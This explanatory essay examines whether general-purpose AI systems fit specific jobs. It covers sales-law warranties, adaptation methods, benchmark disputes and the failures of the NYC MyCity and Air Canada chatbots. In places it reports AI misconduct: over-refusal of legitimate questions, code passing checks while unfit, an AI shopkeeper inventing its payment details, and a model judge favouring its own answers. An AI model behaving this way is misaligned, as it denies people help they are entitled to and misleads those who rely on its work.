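# Fitness for purpose of general-purpose AI systems deployed in specific tasks

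## What it means for a general-purpose system to be fit for a purpose

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Familiar examples are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies and public bodies now use these models for specific jobs, such as drafting a doctor's notes, answering questions about city services, searching case law, sorting job applications and talking to children through a toy. The resulting product is fit for purpose if it suits its job. The model's general ability does not guarantee this, because a product can fail the people who depend on it even when its model does well across a wide range of tests.

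Suppose a company trains a language model and two products run on it. A software firm gives the model instructions for helping eleven-year-olds with homework and sells the product to schools. A contractor connects the same model to a local council's rules on welfare payments, and the council puts the result on its website to advise residents on what they can claim. The *model* is the trained artefact that both products share, and the company that trained it may not know about either product. A *system* is a usable product built on a model, including its interface, instructions, documents and tools, so the example contains two systems. A system that can serve many purposes, such as an office chatbot, is a general-purpose AI system. *Adaptation* is fitting the general model to one function through instructions, retrieved documents, further training, filters or connected tools. The *provider*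 of a system is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The software firm is the homework helper's provider. The *deployer* uses a system in its own work or offers it to its public, as the schools and the council do.

### The warranty in sales law

The idea of fitness for a purpose is much older than software. Under the British *Sale of Goods Act 1893*, if a buyer made known the particular purpose of the goods in a way that showed reliance on the seller's skill or judgement, the sale carried an implied condition that the goods would be reasonably fit for that purpose. The American rule is in section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted (text and official comment in D.C. Council, 1963). The warranty arises when the seller, at the time of contracting, has reason to know the buyer's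 particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller to choose suitable goods. The buyer need not state the purpose if the circumstances make it plain.

The official comment illustrates the point with shoes. People generally use shoes to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains. The shoes can then be good for ordinary walking while the seller is still in breach of the warranty. British law also separates these two standards. Under the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, satisfactory quality can include fitness for all the purposes for which people commonly buy goods of that kind, while a separate term covers any particular purpose that the buyer makes known. This division fits a general-purpose model poorly. Its common uses include nearly everything that people do with text, so an assurance that it suits them gives a buyer little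 information about any single use.

The buyer's reliance on the seller matters as much as the seller's knowledge of the buyer's purpose. According to the American comment, a buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller's judgement and so gets no warranty of fitness. A council that orders a named model from its contractor is close to that position, and would be in a better one if it described its residents and left the choice of model to the contractor.

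A seller's diligence is no defence if the product is unfit. In *Frost v Aylesbury Dairy* (1905), a woman died of typhoid from infected milk, and the court held that the milk was unfit even though no amount of skill would have let the dairy find the defect (trading-standards notes, NWTF 2012). Careful development is evidence that a product is likely to be fit, but a carefully developed product can still be unfit.

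British consumer law has since extended the rule to digital content. The explanatory notes to the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* describe a parent who tells a trader that a pre-school child will use a piece of educational software. If the software suits only an older child, it is not fit for that purpose, even though nothing in it is broken. An email sent just before the download is unlikely to count as making the purpose known.

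Businesses that buy access to AI models get much less protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaim all implied warranties, including fitness for a particular purpose, and leave customers to judge whether outputs suit their use and where a person should review them. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has similar terms. It is also unclear whether a service rented over the internet counts as "goods", so sales law is a surer source for the concept of fitness than for a remedy. The disclaimers still have some logic, because one of the warranty's two conditions is that the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose, and a model developer with thousands of customers often does not. The contractor who builds the benefits adviser does know its purpose.

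### Verification and validation

Engineers draw a related distinction between verification and validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as proof that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA runs validation tests under realistic or simulated conditions to determine how well the product works for typical users.

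A product can meet its requirements and still fail to meet the customer's need if the requirements are wrong. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in slides for a systems-engineering symposium, therefore apply validation to the requirements as well as to the finished product, checking whether they represent the customer's need. Suppose the council requires its benefits adviser to reply within five seconds, link to an official page and use plain English. The adviser might do all three and still be of little use to residents who do not know the name of the payment they need.

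The contracts also separate verification from validation. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform in all material respects with their documentation, which covers verification. It does not guarantee that the services will meet the customer's requirements, and it leaves validation to the customer, who is solely responsible for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for the customer's use.

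Both traditions imply that fitness is a relation between a system, a task, the people who use the system and the setting in which they use it. A reply that gives a hint and then asks the user a question may be good teaching in the homework helper, but in the benefits adviser it leaves a claimant without the figure she came for. Fitness also depends on who the users are, because a trained caseworker may spot an outdated income limit that a first-time claimant would act on.

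As *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act also treats accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. Providers have to judge accuracy against the intended purpose (the use they declare) and the context of deployment. Similarly, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that a model that appears fair in one use may do harm in another, depending on the population, the decision at stake and how an organisation has built the model into its work.

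A model on its own cannot be fit for a purpose, but facts about it can rule out a use. For example, if the model cannot read Polish, no contractor can build a good adviser for Polish-speaking claimants from that model alone.

### Systems with and without a task

For most of the history of applied machine learning, developers chose the task before training began. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer of a task-specific system collects past inputs with the correct answer for each, then trains the system to reproduce those answers in the hope that it will also predict new cases. A typical example is a credit-scoring model, which takes facts about a borrower and returns a probability of default.

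Developers train general-purpose models through self-supervision. The model learns to fill in words hidden from a huge body of text, or to predict the next word, and the text itself contains the correct answers. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which lets it attempt translation, summaries or tax questions without specific training for them. Another organisation can then adapt the model without knowing how it was built. Wang and colleagues still classify a model as general-purpose after it has been tuned for a single prediction task.

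Lawmakers were unprepared for this difference. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the idea of intended purpose to product-safety law. They point out that the European Commission built its 2021 proposal for the Act around this idea, a year after the release of GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose.

Wang and colleagues argue that fixing the task in training gives evaluators three advantages. Their evaluations can be *targeted*, because the training objective already defines success. They can be *properly scoped*, because the evaluators know what the system is for and which inputs it will receive. They can also be *reproducible*, because different evaluators with the same inputs, outputs and metrics can check one another's results. For the credit model, the evaluator holds back some past loans from training, runs the model on them and counts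 the errors, a test that closely resembles the model's job.

They argue that these properties no longer hold for a general-purpose model. With no task to test against, evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, using sets of questions that often have little in common with real work. They think the link between a capability score and performance in a particular job is often weak. Specifying the task well does not fully solve this problem, because the instructions and further training that a downstream firm adds can change the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Tests of the model alone also leave out users and institutions, an error they call the "framing trap".

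The argument is persuasive about models, its main concern. Wang and colleagues warn legislators against rules that depend on testing a model before anyone knows its use, and they say that concrete harms show up only in the combination of model and application. This leaves open what happens once a deployer has chosen the application.

### Fixing the task at deployment

A deployer who fixes the task gets back a good part of what was missing, though how much depends on the job.

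When a job has checkable answers, the target is the easiest part to recover. Caseworkers can write a few hundred benefits questions, agree on the correct reply to each and mark the adviser against them. This is harder for the homework helper, because teachers may disagree about what a good hint is. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper about policing, argues that the difficulty goes much deeper, and that the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper". A narrow-looking tool built on a general model produces open-ended prose, and most such prose has no settled standard of success. A summary, for example, may mislead by what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true. The paper cites Rein's 2025 tests of coding models, whose programs passed automatic checks but were frequently unfit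 for use.

This is a serious objection to an AI summary of a witness statement. It has less force when the question is about an income limit, because the council's own rules contain the answer. Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use until researchers have evaluation methods and findings specific to policing, a standard they call achievable. Their more lasting point is about whether evidence from one deployment applies to another. A buyer can learn something about the next deployment of a face-matching tool from findings about an earlier one, because the task stays the same, but the council can learn almost nothing about its benefits adviser from the homework helper's results, even though the model is identical. Relins and Birks conclude that each deployment needs its own evidence. That is probably too strong for two neighbouring councils with the same adviser, the same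 model version and similar rules, but it is right for most pairs of uses.

Giving a general-purpose system a specific task only partly limits its scope. Nobody can ask a credit-scoring model for medical advice, because its input form has no place for the question. The benefits adviser accepts any text, and often only a written instruction sets its boundary. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well such instructions hold. It tested 21 single-purpose assistants, each with a role, a list of permitted and forbidden behaviour and a stock reply for anything outside that role. The test included 3,351 plainly off-topic exam questions, along with questions that belonged to the job.

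In English, assistants running on Qwen-3 (235B) refused 99% of off-topic questions and accepted 99% of legitimate ones. Those on Llama-3.3 (70B) refused only 70% of off-topic questions, and those on Llama-3.1 (8B) only 25%. Mistral (24B) refused nearly all of them but also refused 27% of legitimate questions. Extra prompting that pointed the model back to its instructions or to the user's question improved refusals considerably. These are open-weight models from 2025, so the percentages should not be taken as a measure of current models. The differences between models are a more durable finding, because the assistants had the same instructions whichever model ran them. A deployer can restrict a general-purpose model to its task, but has to test the restriction on that specific model and count the legitimate questions it refuses as well as the off-topic questions it answers.

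Reproducibility also needs a different meaning. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that repeating the exact same prompt at temperature zero still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 (8B), both small, old models. Much of this may be harmless rewording, because the outputs overlapped heavily in vocabulary. But *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that an evaluation's conclusions can also change when the only difference is which resample the evaluators draw.

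The remedy is to ask each question many times and report the error rate. If the adviser answers a question wrongly one time in twenty, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault, but fifty independent runs have only about an 8% chance. Two evaluators can then agree on an error rate even if the answers they see are worded differently.

The council's test results apply only to the version of the model it tested, with the same instructions and documents. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI may update its services periodically and must notify the customer when an update materially reduces functionality. An update that leaves the functions intact but changes how the adviser words an eligibility rule would not clearly require notice. A council that cannot keep the version fixed will therefore have to run the tests again.

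## How a general model is adapted to one job, and what adaptation leaves unchanged

The contractor who builds the council's benefits adviser rents a language model and adapts it to the job. Of the five ways to adapt it, only further training changes the model itself. The other four (instructions, retrieved documents, filters and connected tools) change what the model receives or what happens to its output, and leave the model as general as it was.

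### System instructions

System instructions are text that the contractor writes once and the software places before every conversation. For the adviser, the contractor might instruct the model to cover only welfare payments, write in plain English and refer anyone facing eviction to a telephone line. These instructions cost little to write, and the contractor can change a rule in minutes.

The model receives the instructions as text, along with the resident's question, and produces a reply that its training makes likely given both. Nothing in this step blocks a reply that breaks a rule, as program code could. This is why Lei and colleagues found that one model followed the instructions almost perfectly and another failed to follow the same instructions most of the time.

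Good prompting can still improve the answers greatly. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that a strategy called Medprompt took GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The model had no extra medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* lists Medprompt's parts. For each exam question, the software finds solved examples that resemble it and adds them to the prompt. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The software also repeats the question with the answer options in a different order each time, then combines the results.

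### Retrieval of local documents

The council's benefit rules run to hundreds of pages and change every year, which makes them poorly suited to instructions. Developers usually handle such material with retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software cuts the documents into passages and typically converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a resident asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages, often with a link to the source.

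Letting the model search the council's documents gives it facts that were not in its training data, and staff can correct an outdated fact by replacing a document. But the search may return last year's income limit, or find a rule and miss the exception three pages later. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may misread it or answer from what it learned in training.

In 2023, sellers of legal research tools advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination, meaning output unsupported by the source material or by fact. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) then ran the first preregistered evaluation of such products, fixing their method before collecting results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of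 the time.

The legal products did better than GPT-4 used as an ordinary chatbot, but they still fell far short of their advertising. Even at the 17% rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have had an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination. The products date from early 2024, and today's models probably misread fewer passages. A better model helps less when the search fails, because the search results may not show that a later case or an exception is missing.

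### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as two thousand past enquiries, each paired with a caseworker's reply. This changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the new behaviour no longer depends on an instruction.

The method suits jobs that follow an organisation's own rules, which a model can learn from examples. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compared three models at sorting patients' requests to an online hospital service. MacBERT, a small language model with 0.1 billion parameters (weights), had been trained on the hospital's own data. It did better than both Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about seventy times its size, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II. HuatuoGPT-II scored only 0.595 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

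The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, since only MacBERT had been trained on the hospital's data. But that difference is what makes the result useful to a deployer. The task was to apply the hospital's administrative categories, some of which depend on particular words, such as a request for a refill. HuatuoGPT-II's knowledge of how a diabetes drug acts in the body did not help it apply those categories.

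Fine-tuning on a whole field has a more mixed record. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that models given medical training, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all beat general LLaMA-2 models of the same size on clinical reasoning. But *BRIDGE* (2025), a large benchmark of real clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes the gap partly to outdated base models and partly to training data that came mainly from biomedical literature and contained little from patient records.

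*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports a similar pattern, in which only MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Google's open Gemma model, often came close to the top. It warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning does not work, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. It gives forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had, as one possible cause.

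A model adapted to one job can largely avoid losing its general abilities. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than ordinary Gemma models of the same size. On medical images it beat much larger general models, and its smallest version cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. For a hospital with a limited budget, that saving may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

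Fine-tuning is a poor way to store facts that change. Once an income limit is in the weights, council staff cannot find and replace it as they would a document.

### Filters

A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that checks a resident's message before it reaches the main model or the model's reply before it reaches the resident. Unlike an instruction, it can stop a reply outright. It works best on problems that show in the text itself, such as abuse, a bank account number or a question about football. It will pass a reply that gives the wrong income limit unless it can look up the correct figure, because nothing in the text shows the error.

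Filters also block legitimate questions. Suppose the benefits adviser receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them off topic. A filter that catches 95% of the off-topic messages and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop about 48 off-topic messages and 19 legitimate ones, so more than a quarter of the messages it blocks will be proper questions about benefits.

Access restrictions of this kind leave the model's abilities in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Similarly, a resident may still reach the adviser's unrelated abilities by wording her question in a way the contractor did not foresee.

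### Tools

A tool is software that the model can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary code carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. A benefits calculator used this way will do its sums correctly every time. Tools also let a system act, for example by booking an appointment or submitting a form.

Giving a model a calculator does not ensure that the model uses it, enters the right income or reports the answer accurately. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a 2025 experiment in which an AI system ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. The system took payments through the Venmo app but sometimes made up its Venmo address, so the money could not arrive. When staff asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It could write fluent messages to customers throughout. Connecting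 tools also makes errors more serious, because an error in the model's text may lead to a wrong payment.

### Why the fit can still be poor

A system with all five layers in place may still do the job badly. One cause is a conflict between general training and local rules. In England, for example, each council sets its own scheme for reducing the council tax of working-age people on low incomes. A model's training data may contain thousands of pages about such schemes but only a few about this council's. If this council's limit is unusual, the model may give the more common figure even when the correct passage is in the prompt. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) calls this conflict a "tug-of-war" between the model's prior knowledge and outside evidence.

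Once deployed, a system may also receive text or speech that its model handles poorly. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they added violence or a false association. The inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, and the study linked them to long pauses in speech.

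The tests used the 2023 version of Whisper, so the percentages do not describe current speech recognition, but they show how a low average error rate can hide a problem for one group. A clinic for stroke patients would have seen invented sentences more often than average, and its patients are among the people least able to dispute a transcript.

Written records cause similar problems. *BRIDGE* tested 95 language models on 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, even the strongest commercial models in this test were unreliable on tasks that resembled everyday clinical documentation. Exam questions are written in full sentences and contain the facts a candidate needs, whereas a ward note may have private abbreviations, copied paragraphs and an outdated drug list.

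Small changes in a prompt can change the result too. Medprompt shuffles the answer options because a model may favour an option for its position in the list. The benefits adviser answers each question once, as the user worded it, without solved examples or a vote among several answers. If one user writes "I got laid off, what now?" and another asks which payments a redundant worker can claim, the search may return different passages and the model may give different advice. The contractor can add software that rewrites questions in a standard form, but the rewriting may drop a detail that the claim depends on.

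The hardest cause for deployers to anticipate is that performance varies sharply between tasks that look alike. Researchers call this jaggedness. Toner traces the word to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularising it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

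OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often coding agents, systems that write and run code with little supervision, succeed at research work given to them by OpenAI's own staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. Both jobs are technical work at the same AI company, yet a manager who assigned the agents to serving code because they had monitored well would have seen failures rise from about one in five to three in four.

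Performance is also uneven on medical questions, even for current models. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested fourteen language models on 3,076 medical questions and compared them with human experts. The best model scored 94.7% on MedQA, well above the experts' 87%. On PubMedQA, which asks about research papers, it only narrowly beat the experts. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, it fell clearly short of the experts' 90%. A hospital that saw only the MedQA score would reasonably expect expert-level answers on all three tests, but it would be wrong about MedMCQA.

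Specialised models also have gaps. In *PsychiatryBench*, a set of tests for psychiatry, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It outperformed nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on treatment plans, while the best general models reached about 96% on open-ended work of this kind. A clinic that wants help coding diagnoses and a clinic that wants draft treatment plans could reasonably choose different models.

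### General models against specialist products

These causes of misfit may be a reason to prefer a product built for the job, but the early evidence for always doing so is limited. *GastroGPT* compared a model customised for gastroenterology with three general models on ten simulated cases, and a blinded panel of experts rated the answers out of ten. GastroGPT averaged 8.1, Claude 7.0, Google's Bard 5.7 and GPT-4 5.2. However, the team that ran the study had also built GastroGPT, and the general models are now several generations old.

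In late 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported a strong result for general models in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. They tested two products that many American doctors use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three leading general models. The test used 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, marked the answers.

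| System | Type | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | General | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The difference between the general models and the clinical tools was not statistically significant on MedQA. It was large on HealthBench, where the general models' advantage lay in completeness, communication and awareness of context. The makers of the clinical tools do not disclose in detail how the tools work, so Vishwanath and colleagues could only suggest explanations. One was that retrieval can make answers worse if the search finds the wrong material or the model uses it badly. Another was that the general models were stronger. Both are plausible, and in either case adapting a weaker model may not make up the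 difference.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) covers the dispute that followed. The published version of the study appeared in June 2026 with newer general models, which again did better than the clinical tools. Because peer reviewers had worried that general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three doctors from a panel of twelve judged each answer without knowing its source. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging bad methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stood by the study and its disclosures. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce the study. The second objection is fair, since the team had released only some of the questions.

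Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June. They recruited 149 doctors, matched each to questions in their own specialty and showed them two unlabelled answers at a time. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near zero, and GPT-5.5 scored minus 21. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness.

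This study also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, though the researchers had no affiliation with the company and agreed to the plan for data collection. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% finished the survey. The questions came from people who had already chosen OpenEvidence, so they may be the kind it handles best. Every system scored better on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter one. Many of the differences were also slight. When doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 15%, and called the rest about equal.

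The two teams disagreed even on HealthBench. OpenEvidence came last when GPT-4.1 marked answers against fixed criteria, and first when specialist doctors compared answers in pairs. Newer versions of the products may explain some of the difference. The choice of judge probably matters too, since Feng and colleagues found that AI judges often ranked the systems differently from doctors, and that GPT-5.5 notably favoured its own answers. But the AI judges mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so biased marking probably doesn't explain the whole reversal.

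Together, the studies show that a specialist label does not guarantee a better tool, and they give little support to a general rule of choosing the largest model. Feng and colleagues suggest that a tool tuned for one setting can do better than other tools there and worse elsewhere. Some doctors already choose tools by task. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for a simple lookup such as a drug dose and a general model for a tricky case. Neither study measured whether patients did better, which Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, regards as the main missing evidence.

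### What rapid progress changes

General models are improving fast enough to overturn some judgements about fitness within months. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. EconoTimes reports that the unaided success of agents in OpenAI's research teams, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over.

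Gains of this size mean that models can do many more jobs. A firm that rejected an agent for freelance design work in 2025 has good reason to test one again. Progress can also make an adapted model obsolete, as happened to the medical models in *BRIDGE* that were built on outdated base models. A new general model with plain instructions may outperform a product that a contractor spent a year tuning on an old model.

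A buyer still cannot tell from the average which projects are in the successful 41.3%. An agent could succeed on nine in ten jobs of one kind and almost none of another, and a firm usually buys only a few kinds of work. The freelance projects also came with a brief and whatever materials the client supplied. The benefits adviser often has no equivalent to start from, because a resident may not mention that her adult son has moved back in, or know that it affects her claim. A stronger model may be better at asking about her household, but it cannot work out the council's new income limit if nobody has added it to the documents.

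## How a poor fit harms the people a tool serves

If the benefits adviser gives a resident last year's income limit, the resident may never claim money that the council owes her. She probably won't complain, because the answer doesn't look wrong. A tool can also harm people by producing content that is unsuitable for its audience, working less well for some groups, or replacing a person who could have helped.

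### Wrong advice with an institution's authority

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners as part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together on one website. According to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* of the announcement, owners could now ask the bot questions instead of searching page after page. The bot would draw on more than 2,000 city web pages and help owners comply with the rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city's description suggests that, much like the benefits adviser, it used a general model to answer from official documents.

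The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), a reprint of a March 2024 investigation, compares the bot's answers with city law. Reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and the bot answered no. New York bans landlords from refusing tenants over their source of income, with a minor exception for small buildings where the owner or the owner's family lives. The bot also answered that restaurants could refuse cash, although the city had outlawed this in 2020, and that employers could take their workers' tips. When the housing director of a legal aid organisation tested the bot herself, it answered that a landlord could charge any rent, but many of the city's flats are rent-stabilised.

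The bot's users were business owners, but much of the harm could fall on other people. A landlord who followed its advice on vouchers would risk a penalty, while the tenant he turned away would lose a home, perhaps without ever having heard of the chatbot. Workers who lost their tips and customers without a bank account would likewise be harmed by advice given to someone else.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city kept the bot online while Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. Staff added a more prominent warning, which called the bot "a beta product" and asked users to check its answers against the city's web pages and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning also undercut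 the bot's purpose, since the city had offered it to business owners so they would not have to search those pages.

Officials had known of the danger. At a panel that March, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer had led to a lawsuit and said, "That can't happen to government."

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, had decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a few weeks earlier. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about its reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already flown could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused a refund because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's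 reply had linked to that policy.

The tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the other side owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer on the linked page, because the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its site more than another,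 or why they should have to check one against the other. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The chatbot in *Moffatt* was probably not a generative language model, although the case often appears in discussions of generative AI. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an airline spokesperson who said that Air Canada had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence about this. The case therefore shows who may be held responsible for a tool's mistakes, but not how often a general-purpose model makes them.

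It also leaves open whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract, a question raised by Meghan Bridges, a litigator whom the magazine interviewed. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, asks whether a customer can reasonably rely on an AI's advice while knowing that it can be wrong. If a court decided that such reliance was unreasonable, a warning like New York's could protect the deployer without improving the AI's answers.

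### Unequal performance across groups

New York kept its bot for almost two more years. In March 2025 the city added content from 311, its general information service, so residents could ask about childcare or rubbish collection as well as business rules. This is an example of scope expansion, the gradual use of a system for functions beyond those it was defined and tested for. The bot was still officially in beta, and the city's technology office told auditors it had no plans to change that.

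The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) covered the bot. The technology office said it already tested the bot for weaknesses, and as evidence supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary was too brief for the auditors to tell whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

By the time of the audit, the bot was also refusing questions that it should have answered. Users who asked about rubbish collection, business licences or cash assistance were told that its knowledge was limited to New York City government topics, even though all three are such topics. The office's own staff had reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have handled, and it had left 23 of them, on government services and programmes, unanswered.

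Small differences in wording could determine whether the bot refused to answer. The auditors typed "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful. When they changed the ending to "for 5 year old kid", the bot gave a detailed answer. Even writing "nyc" in lower case could change the result. The auditors concluded that the bot might disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

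That conclusion is plausible, but the audit didn't measure it. The bot also refused a question about business waste, then answered it in detail when the auditors asked the identical question again, so one failure and one success with two wordings could be chance. The Markup had found similar errors when it asked its questions in other languages, but that doesn't show that speakers of those languages got more errors than English speakers. Koenecke's study of invented sentences in Whisper's transcripts is stronger evidence of unequal performance because it directly compared speakers with and without aphasia.

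A refusal is also likely to harm some people more than others. A fluent English speaker may reword the question and try again, while a parent with little English may conclude that the city has no summer camps.

The technology office defended the bot with averages, which don't show whether it served every group well. The office claimed accuracy of more than 95%, but the auditors found that this figure left out some of the questions users had asked. When all questions were included, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%, so between one in fourteen and one in seven questions did not get an accurate answer.

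The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors stressed that 71% of the ratings were negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, and the auditors were right to object to that. But the auditors' figure probably overstates dissatisfaction, since annoyed users may be more likely to rate an answer.

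The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January and said it was costing about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a note that the beta test had ended. Mamdani's government has not abandoned AI altogether. In July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described a mayor under pressure both to expand the use of AI and to restrict it.

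### Content unsuitable for the audience

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, was tested far more than MyCity's bot seems to have been. University researchers wrote its programme, and X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the technology. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, which led women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images and critical comments. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, and an algorithm judged the tone of each message to help choose among them.

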